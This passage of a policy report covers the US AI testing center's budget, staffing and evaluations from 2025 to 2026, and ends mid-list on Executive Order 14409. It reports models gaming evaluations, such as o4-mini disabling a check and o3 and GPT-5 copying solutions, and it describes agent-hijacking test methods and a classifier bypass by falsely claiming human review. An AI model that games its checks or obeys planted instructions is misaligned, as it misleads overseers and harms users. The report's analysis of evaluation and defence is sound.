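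Later evidence can support either man's view. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Center announced new agreements with companies to test models before release. The Center's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest," and described that work as being about frontier AI and "its national security implications."

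## What happened to federal staff and research money, 2025 to 2026

Congress gave the Center $10 million in fiscal year 2026 (which began in October 2025), the same amount as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Center's mandate therefore changed without a budget cut, but also without the extra money its supporters wanted. The large losses were in NIST's wider staff and at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields outside medicine. Most of those losses had little to do with AI safety. The main exception is research on misinformation, which NSF stopped supporting as a matter of policy in April 2025.

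### Staff at NIST

In February 2025, it looked as if layoffs might end the AI Safety Institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire as many as 500 probationary employees. Probationary employees are mostly people in their first year, who are easier to fire, and the institute was only fifteen months old. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted."

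The firings on March 3 were much smaller. Axios (2025) counted 73 people, 42 of them in the offices that hand out semiconductor subsidies, and found no technical staff among them. A federal court had recently ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to make such firings. One affected employee complained in Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it."

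NIST lost far more people through ordinary departures than through firings. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) uses data from the personnel office to show that more than 700 people left the agency in 2025 and that it shrank by 17 percent. Only about 80 of them took the administration's offer of paid leave in exchange for resigning, and NIST completed no formal layoffs. Excluding those 80 and the people fired in March, some 550 left in other ways. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 percent, NSF by more than 30 percent, and the Geological Survey by around 20 percent. NIST's losses were worse than the government average but not unusual for a science agency.

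The Information Technology Laboratory, which does NIST's AI measurement work outside the Center, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left at the start of 2026. Its director, Kevin Stine, gave these figures to an advisory board, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Stine said the shortage had forced a "very focused discussion on prioritization," with emerging technologies and the administration's priorities at the top, so AI work was relatively protected. The program that checks encryption products for federal buyers was less protected. Its last 30 reviews had taken an average of 348 days each, and its manager said the queue would have been shorter without the departures. The cuts hurt security work too, which suggests that nobody designed them to move NIST from safety to security.

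NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 81 AI positions in 2025 and 93 in 2026, while positions across its research account fell from 2,675 to 2,450. In full-time equivalents, AI staff were to rise from 67 to 82. But a position can be vacant, and the government had frozen most hiring. The figures also combine the Center with the rest of NIST's AI work, so the Center's own headcount can't be determined from them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, mentions departures from the Center but gives no number. The Center had no permanent director by then.

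### The Center's budget

In the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million of it through the Center, according to Federal Budget IQ. The think tank IFP also counted a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan brought the Center's working budget to about $15 million a year.

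The Associated Press put the Center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute. Even with the loan included, the Center's funding is less than a fifth of the UK institute's. IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. That comparison is not very useful, because testing a model does not cost more in a country with a bigger government.

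IFP's estimate of what the Center's assigned work would cost is a better guide. IFP spoke with people at evaluation organizations, looked at staffing at bodies such as the UK institute, and allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. It concluded that the Center would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's June 2025 announcement, and $26 million for a minimal version. The minimal version could run basic tests for cyber and weapons risks and examine Chinese models, but could not afford to work with the Pentagon's research agency on interpretability, control and robustness. IFP was campaigning for a bigger budget, so its estimates may be too high, but the Center's actual budget is well below even $26 million.

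The administration asked Congress to increase the Center's 2027 budget by $16 million, to $27 million, and add 34 positions. (In a June presentation, NIST gave the total as $28 million, apparently because it counted an inflation adjustment as new money for the Center.) Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems for performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." The new jobs include five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, but no social scientists. In the spring of 2026, shortly before the public reports stopped, NIST set a target of publishing eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if it got the money and four if it did not.

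AI was the only NIST research program for which the administration sought a funding increase above inflation. The table shows appropriations in millions of dollars.

| NIST program | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Core measurement science and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | 284.7 |
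| All laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |

Money for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13 million from 2025 to 2026, even though the agency's total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of the 2026 total was earmarks, money that Congress assigns to particular outside projects. For 2027, the House proposed $725 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration had proposed, according to an updated presentation by Gates and Szakal.

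Both parties say the Center needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that it struggles to recruit testers who could earn more in industry. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whose bill would write the Center into law, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year. The bill included $20 million. In committee, Obernolte had proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for it.

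### Universities and nonprofits that work with NIST

According to a NIST presentation (2026), the Center had agreements in March 2026 with RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois, and METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities. Such agreements give the Center access to private benchmarks and data and let it share improved versions of those benchmarks. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and services, but it cannot give its partner money.

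The institute's old consortium also uses this kind of contract. It had more than 290 members in March 2026, up from more than 280 in December 2024, so the revised agreement of March 2025 did not cause a mass exit, though the count does not measure how many members still do any work for NIST. In the same presentation NIST promised a "re-envisioned" consortium, and in May it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. The White House had already used that name in the Action Plan, which gave members the job of developing measurements "to promote the development of AI." That purpose is broad enough to include almost any measurement research, but it gives researchers no particular reason to study safety.

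Some of NIST's work on everyday harms survived. In March 2026, NIST still listed ARIA, the program for assessing the effects of AI in realistic settings, and an effort to test whether forensic tools can reliably detect deepfakes. The first set of data and tools from the deepfake effort was due in September.

NIST wrote in its 2027 budget submission that it would follow a government-wide rule against using federal funds to publish research results unless a law requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. Computer scientists can post papers online for free, so the rule may affect them little if it covers only journal fees. It would matter more if agencies used advance approval to decide which findings get published.

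### The end of misinformation grants

On April 18, 2025, NSF announced that it had terminated awards that did not fit its priorities, including awards on diversity and "misinformation/disinformation," Eos reported. NSF said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if people could use that research to infringe Americans' "constitutionally protected speech rights," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The objection was that such research helps officials or companies decide which opinions to suppress.

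Under the rule, the government clearly ended support for research because of its subject. That subject overlaps with AI safety, since language models can produce false claims in large numbers with little effort. It is unclear whether the rule covers every study of false statements by AI. A researcher measuring how often a chatbot gets medical facts wrong is not trying to police anyone's speech, but NSF did not tell applicants how its staff would view such a project.

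Estimates of the first round of cancellations vary. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, claimed 402 cancelled grants and $233 million in savings, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) drew on a leaked spreadsheet listing around 430 grants worth about $328 million. Nearly two dozen of those grants (about 5 percent) concerned disinformation, election security, protecting computer-controlled physical systems, or a scholarship program that trains cybersecurity workers.

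That group is an odd mixture for an administration that made cybersecurity a priority. The cancelled grants also included work on detecting deepfakes. Three months later, the White House asked NIST to consider expanding that work. NSF probably cancelled grants quickly and in bulk, based more on words associated with diversity or misinformation than on their technical content.

### Technical safety research at NSF

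NSF's program on safe learning-enabled systems was its most direct investment in AI safety. Applicants had to show how they would detect unsafe behavior in systems that learn from data, or how they would make those systems withstand extreme events. NSF announced $10.9 million for the first 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov. The charity Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program.

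NSF now lists the program as archived, but its last application deadline passed a year before Trump took office. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gave only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. The administration therefore did not close a program that was still taking applications, though it could have opened another round.

NSF also kept funding some work of this kind through other channels. NSF award 2612141 supports methods for judging whether autonomous systems are safe in unfamiliar surroundings, and NSF award 2517707 concerns robots and vehicles that misread what their sensors pick up. Both deal with accidents such as collisions, which are a different problem from a language model deceiving its user. The awards are therefore better evidence that NSF still accepted the word "safety" than that it was funding research on frontier models. NSF still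 lists its *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* program as active.

Later counts of cancelled grants also show that technical AI research was not the main target. Granted's *NSF Data Reveals STEM Education Bore the Brunt of 1,752 Grant Cuts* (2026) summarizes NSF's own list, which reached 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, including 839 science education grants worth $888 million. *NSF Summary*, by Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled federal grants, lists about 1,040. Of these, 85 grants worth $44.6 million came from the computer science directorate, or about 8 percent of the grants and 7 percent of the money. Grant Witness' table does not break the 85 down by topic, so some may have been on AI safety or fairness.

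The totals differ partly because some grants were reinstated. According to Physics Today, Grant Witness listed 1,552 grants as cancelled in August 2025 and another 417 as possibly reinstated after appeals, settlements or court orders. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) estimated that $762 million was still owed on terminated grants as of June 2026.

### The wider fall in science funding

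A safety researcher was probably more likely to lose out on funding because NSF made fewer awards of every kind. It made about 8,650 in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985 and about a quarter below the average for the previous four years, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Partway through fiscal 2026 it had made 2,179, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in 2021 to 2024. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that in April 2026 NSF also suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, over claims that researchers had not disclosed enough about foreign funding.

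A lack of appropriations does not explain the 2026 slowdown. The administration had proposed cutting NSF's budget for that year by more than half, but Congress gave it $8.75 billion, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*. For 2027, the administration requested $3.96 billion, less than half the 2026 budget, and the House bill offered $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

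Overall, federal priorities moved toward building and using AI. The administration's 2027 budget proposed spending more on AI research and cutting about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). That agency's experts had helped test o1. Defense research also lost staff. The Office of Naval Research lost more than 400 people, about 14 percent, by Zhang's count. The Action Plan's Pentagon-led research program came without a budget, so it is not evidence that defense money replaced what universities lost.

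### What the award records leave out

Lists of terminated grants miss some researchers who lost funding, because they cover only projects that had already won money. In April 2025 NSF's grants office also sent back approved proposals that were awaiting a final signature, according to FABBS's *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025). The records of terminated grants may also be incomplete. NSF's staff union said it had learned of plans to delete terminated awards from the agency's public database, Nextgov/FCW reported.

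Researchers also had reason to avoid certain subjects. NSF's leaders told staff to screen new proposals for topics that might not fit the agency's priorities, according to Education Week (2025). An applicant who knows this may drop a study of biased hiring software or describe it as a study of reliability. Neither change would be visible in the award records, which would list the reworded project as an ordinary reliability grant and omit the abandoned one. Maddy Jalbert learned by email that NSF had ended her postdoctoral fellowship, but individual accounts like hers document cancellations and cannot show how many other researchers changed their plans.

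## What the Center tested and published, mid-2025 to May 2026

Between June 2025 and May 2026, the Center published three evaluations of particular models, all Chinese. It kept testing American models, often before release, but the public learned about those tests mainly from the companies.

### The published record

The table draws on NIST's list of the Center's releases, the Center's research blog (published under its initials, CAISI), and slides that NIST presented in March 2026. It omits announcements of agreements and requests for public comment. Dates are approximate for publications that don't give an exact one.

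| Date | Publication | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Chinese models |
| December 2025 | Write-up on cheating in agent tests | American and Chinese | Testing methods |
| About December 2025 | Post on measurement science | None | Testing methods |
| December 12, 2025 | Evaluation of a Moonshot AI model | Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese models |
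| Early 2026 | Draft guidelines for automated evaluations | None | Testing methods |
| Early 2026 | Report on statistical models for evaluations | None | Testing methods |
| Early 2026 | Report on monitoring AI after deployment | None | Testing methods |
| Early 2026 | Post on reviewing test transcripts with AI | None | Testing methods |
| Early 2026 | Practices for measuring AI, with foreign institutes | None | Testing methods |
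| March 2026 | Paper and post on a hijacking competition | 13 frontier models | Agent security |
| May 1, 2026 | Evaluation of a DeepSeek model | V4 Pro | Chinese models |

Of the Center's eleven publications, seven were on testing methods, three on Chinese models and one on agent security. None focused on biological or chemical weapons, although the Commerce Department had named both in June 2025. None measured discrimination, fraud or harm to ordinary users, and the AI Safety Institute had done little of that either. The government's choice of models to report on changed more clearly. In 2024, both of the institute's main reports evaluated an unreleased American model. In the later period, American models appeared only for comparison with Chinese ones or as examples in research on testing.

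### The DeepSeek evaluation

In its first report under the new mandate, CAISI compared three models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek lets anyone download (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The Center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance.

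The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. The scores below, in percent, come from the table that CAISI published in December when it added Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
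|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

The results in the table are more favorable to DeepSeek than the headline was. V3.1 was better at fixing bugs than gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that anyone can download, and it beat both gpt-oss and Opus 4 in mathematics. Its main weakness was hacking, where it trailed the best American model by 30 points or more.

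The Center found that one American model achieved performance similar to the best DeepSeek model's at a cost 35 percent lower on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini.

The security tests produced the largest differences. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent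 for the American reference models.

The Center also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated them four times as often as the American ones. The Center found that downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

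Lutnick used the report to warn that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." The report's findings on hijacking and jailbreaks support caution about letting a DeepSeek agent manage someone's email. Lutnick's comment that "American AI dominates" is about competition, and most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance rather than safety.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center published its second evaluation on December 12, 2025, covering Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on November 6. The Center reported that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones, and called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. That description fits the Cybench score, which did not change, better than the CVE-Bench score, which rose by almost 14 points.

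This time the Center ran the censorship test in four languages. It listed Party talking points for each question and measured what share of them a model's answers agreed with, on average. In Chinese, Kimi and R1-0528 each agreed with about 26 percent. Kimi agreed with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed this difference, which is useful to anyone deciding where to deploy the model. The Center had added questions since September, so the scores from the two reports are not comparable. It published no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi.

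For DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, CAISI introduced a way of combining scores from different benchmarks into a single number. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The Center estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the Center set the scale so that 200 more points of ability triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by more than twelve, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

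On this scale V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models released only two months earlier. The Center attributed the difference to the choice of tests, because V4 Pro did worse on tasks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two sets whose questions were not public. The Center had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is good protection against choosing ones that favor American models. The hacking figure is weaker because it rests on a single benchmark, and the Center estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

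The cost finding was the opposite of the 2025 one. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The Center would have had little reason to publish this if it were only writing publicity for American companies.

The Center's V4 Pro report has no section on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. In *Security Stress Test*, Pelrine reported for the research group FAR.AI that low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on V4 Pro. This is a national security finding, so the Center's narrower mandate does not explain why its own report has nothing similar.

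### What a comparison with American models can show

A comparison like this helps a buyer choose between two products, but it is much less useful for judging whether either is safe enough. The American models' 8 percent is far lower than 94 percent, but it still means that they helped with about one in twelve openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used. For hijacking, the Center's public summary gave only the ratio, and a model that is 12 times as safe as a very unsafe one can still fail often. A ranking also would not reveal a fault that all the models share, such as a tendency to report unfinished work as done.

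Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a test of its refusals measures how easily a person can misuse it by prompting alone. The Center made this point in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July.

The harshest criticism of the DeepSeek report came from a developer who makes models without the usual refusals. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it a "political hit piece" and made several specific complaints:

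- The Center did not compare DeepSeek with other downloadable models such as Llama or Mistral, which also have fewer safeguards than commercial services.
- It blurred the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China with the use of a downloaded copy, which sends nothing anywhere.
- It used private benchmarks that nobody outside can reproduce.
- It tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias.

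The first complaint is partly right because the Center's headline security figures do not separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of its being downloadable and cheaply made, although the Center did include gpt-oss. On the second complaint, Hartford is right that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying. But running a copy on your own computer does not prevent hijacking, because the weakness is in the model and an attacker only has to get it to process a malicious email.

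Outsiders can't check private benchmarks, but developers can't train on them either, and the V4 Pro results suggest that preventing such training matters. In that evaluation, the Center reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to show that it was running the model properly. The complaint about political bias seems to me the strongest of the four, because the Center published no test of whether American models favor the US government's account of events, and a measure built only from Chinese talking points cannot detect that bias.

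The Center compared GLM-5.2 with other downloadable Chinese models and with American models. It found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but that the model answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The Center ran the Chinese models from downloaded copies, and warned that tests of the developers' own online services might give different results, especially on security.

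### How the Center measures agent hijacking

Hijacking is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell its user's requests from those a stranger has written into a web page. CAISI's *Technical Blog* on hijacking describes how the Center tests for this weakness. The AI Safety Institute first published the post on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office, and the later work builds on it.

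The test starts from AgentDojo, a public framework by researchers at ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat system and a bank. It then goes as follows:

1. The testers give the agent an ordinary job, such as summarizing the user's messages.
2. They hide an attack in the data that the agent will read while doing the job. The attack tells the agent to do something else.
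3. They let the agent work, and count it as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.
4. They repeat this over many combinations of job and attack and report the share that succeed.

Staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and added three dangerous goals for the attacker: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and emailing personalized phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models that resisted AgentDojo's attacks best.

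The strongest attack that came with the framework worked 11 percent of the time, which by itself would have made the model look fairly safe. The testers then worked with the UK institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random portion of the workspace jobs and measured them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the examples used to develop it. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

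Repeated tries also helped the attacker. For five of the attacker's goals, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on one try to 80 percent within 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57 percent chance, an attacker would almost never fail 25 times in a row, so the remaining 20 percent must come from cases that the model resisted nearly every time. The Center advised against relying on averages, because one of the five goals was to send a harmless email and another was to steal a user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

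By March 2026 the Center had built an imitation of Google's office software, filled with thousands of files that language models had written. It had also built a system that finds attacks automatically through evolutionary search, varying attacks and keeping the ones that work best. With this system the Center can measure how much effort it takes to break a model, which is a better guide to security than resistance to a fixed list of known attacks.

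The Center also helped analyze a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

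In the accompanying paper, Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026) focused on attacks that stay hidden from the user. Most users see only an agent's final answer, so an attack can do damage while the reply looks normal. The research team includes staff of Anthropic and Meta, which may matter because the study tests how well leading companies' models resist attacks.

This work applies well beyond national security. Most people who give an agent access to their inbox are at risk from ordinary thieves, and they lose their savings or files in the same way whether the attacker is a criminal or a foreign spy. When the Center asked the public for information on agent security in early 2026, it warned that agent security flaws "may impact public safety" and weaken consumer confidence, MeriTalk reported. The Center received about 400 replies.

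### Models that cheat on tests

In December 2025 the Center published a study of AI models cheating on its evaluations. It defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers have built it, in a way that makes the score invalid. NIST's overview of the study divides the cases into "solution contamination," in which the model finds the answer in a source it shouldn't have used, and "grader gaming," in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

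The Center had kept the transcripts of its earlier tests. It built a tool that uses language models to search them for suspicious behavior, and staff checked every case of successful cheating by hand. CAISI gave these examples:

- On Cybench, GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 searched the internet for other people's solutions to the hacking puzzles and copied out the answer.
- On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and read how the real programmers had fixed it.
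- On the same benchmark, o4-mini had to fix a bug that set off an internal check. It switched off the check.
- On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to crash a server. It sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding.

Successful cheating was rare. It accounted for 0.3 percent of the logs on each of Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8 percent on the Center's private version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models the Center checked on Cybench, ten of them American, tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle without solving it.

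The finding matters for the DeepSeek comparison because the models that got around the intended flaw on CVE-Bench were all American, including Opus 4, which had the top score there. The cheating rate across all models was 4.8 percent, so cheating can't explain a 30-point lead unless Opus 4 cheated far more than the others. But it did make some published scores a little too high.

The Center changed its methods as a result. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that coding tests now run without internet access and that cyber tests limit it to software installation and a list of approved sites. Staff also rewrote unclear rules. The old CVE-Bench instructions did not tell models that they had to use the specified flaw, so a model that crashed the server by other means broke no stated rule.

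For safety researchers, the behavior matters as much as the scores, because a model that disables a check to pass a test might also disable one in a bank's software to finish a job on time. In its *Background* to the study, the Center declined to judge whether a model knew or should have known that it was breaking the spirit of the task, and called willingness to do so "a separate and important issue." Still, these transcripts are the closest thing to a propensity evaluation of American models that the Center published in this period. They came from a project to improve measurement, which suggests that the mandate left some room for such work when staff could present it as a matter of accuracy.

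### The testing of American models

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

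The agreements allow testing before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. According to NIST's March slides, the companies also waive their terms of service, which would otherwise forbid jailbreaking, and the two sides share results confidentially. By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased models. It published no reports on American models from these evaluations during the period.

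The public learned about the findings only from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the Center, and CAISI (2025) published a three-paragraph notice that referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025) was more specific about the American side. It reported that the Center found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the product's defenses made the flaws useless, but when they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

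Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns the classifiers it uses to detect jailbreaks. Testers from the two governments had access to unprotected versions of the models, details of the defenses, and the classifiers' live scores. They found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the text could bypass the classifiers entirely. Another attack hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned that part of its defenses rather than just fixing the single flaw. Anthropic did not separate the American findings from the British ones.

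The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives the best account of an evaluation before release. Anthropic wrote that the Center and other parts of the government had one week to assess the model's cyber abilities. The Center ran the model on hundreds of hacking challenges and had it help human experts with real tasks. The testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and commercial software, which the Center was to report to the software's maintainers. The card also has a section on biological red-teaming with the Center.

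Anthropic listed misalignment among the subjects that the Center and the UK institute had covered between them. The card's alignment chapter has a section on the UK institute's tests but none on the Center's, so the UK institute probably did most or all of the misalignment testing.

### Whether a narrower mandate produced better tests

Dean Ball argued for a narrower mandate, implying that a small office would do better work if it concentrated on a few serious dangers. The Center's tests did get deeper. In 2024 the institute's cyber test of Claude consisted of 40 puzzles with known answers. Sixteen months later the Center was finding previously unknown flaws in real software, and its work on ChatGPT Agent closed a security hole that could have harmed ordinary customers. Given those two results, I doubt that the narrower mandate made the Center less useful.

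Crediting the mandate for the improvement is harder, because the hijacking method and the companies' agreements both predate it. The models had also improved enough that any competent tester would have had to move on to harder problems. Opus 4.6 averaged 93 percent on the part of Cybench that Anthropic ran, nearly three times the 2024 Claude's score on the full set. Access had improved as well, and the companies gave that as the reason for the more complex findings.

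The UK institute is the best available comparison because it worked with the same companies in the same months but kept testing a wider range of subjects. OpenAI credited it with more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse, and it also tested Opus 4.6 for misalignment. Its budget was much larger than the Center's. Its record suggests that a government tester with enough money and access can test many subjects in depth. An office as small as the Center probably had to choose between depth and breadth, and concentrating on cyberattack was a reasonable choice.

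Companies have little reason to publicize tests that went badly or problems they did not fix, so the published successes are a favorable sample of the 40-odd evaluations. They are also hard to check. The account of the Center's cyber assessment of Opus 4.6 is one paragraph in Anthropic's system card, with no scores, whereas the 2024 Claude's results on each of the institute's tests are public, along with comparisons to its rivals.

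## Testing goes to the National Security Agency and public reports stop, from June 2026

The Center lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns was out in April after four days, Axios reported. The reported reason was Burns's past work at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power.

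Chris Fall ran the Center next and was in charge when it announced its May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months, with no public explanation. NIST's director then became acting head. The Center had no lasting leader in the months when other officials were handing part of its work to the NSA, though neither departure is evidence that anyone interfered with a particular test.

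### The draft that Trump dropped in May

The White House had planned to issue its order on frontier AI in May. On May 20, Axios reported that the draft covered cybersecurity around advanced models and a voluntary framework for developers to tell the government about new releases. Trump called off the signing the next day. He said he worried that the order could become a "blocker" to innovation, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). The article also mentions infighting in the administration and chief executives who could not attend at such short notice.

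The May draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. The shorter period is the main known change in the signed order. The Next Web credits the order with meeting industry's concerns by making participation voluntary, but participation was already voluntary in the May draft.

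Thirty days is more than four times as long as the Center had for its cyber assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It is probably too short for an uplift study with novices in a laboratory, but the order does not require one.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3 of the text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a new system. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The system works as follows:

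1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
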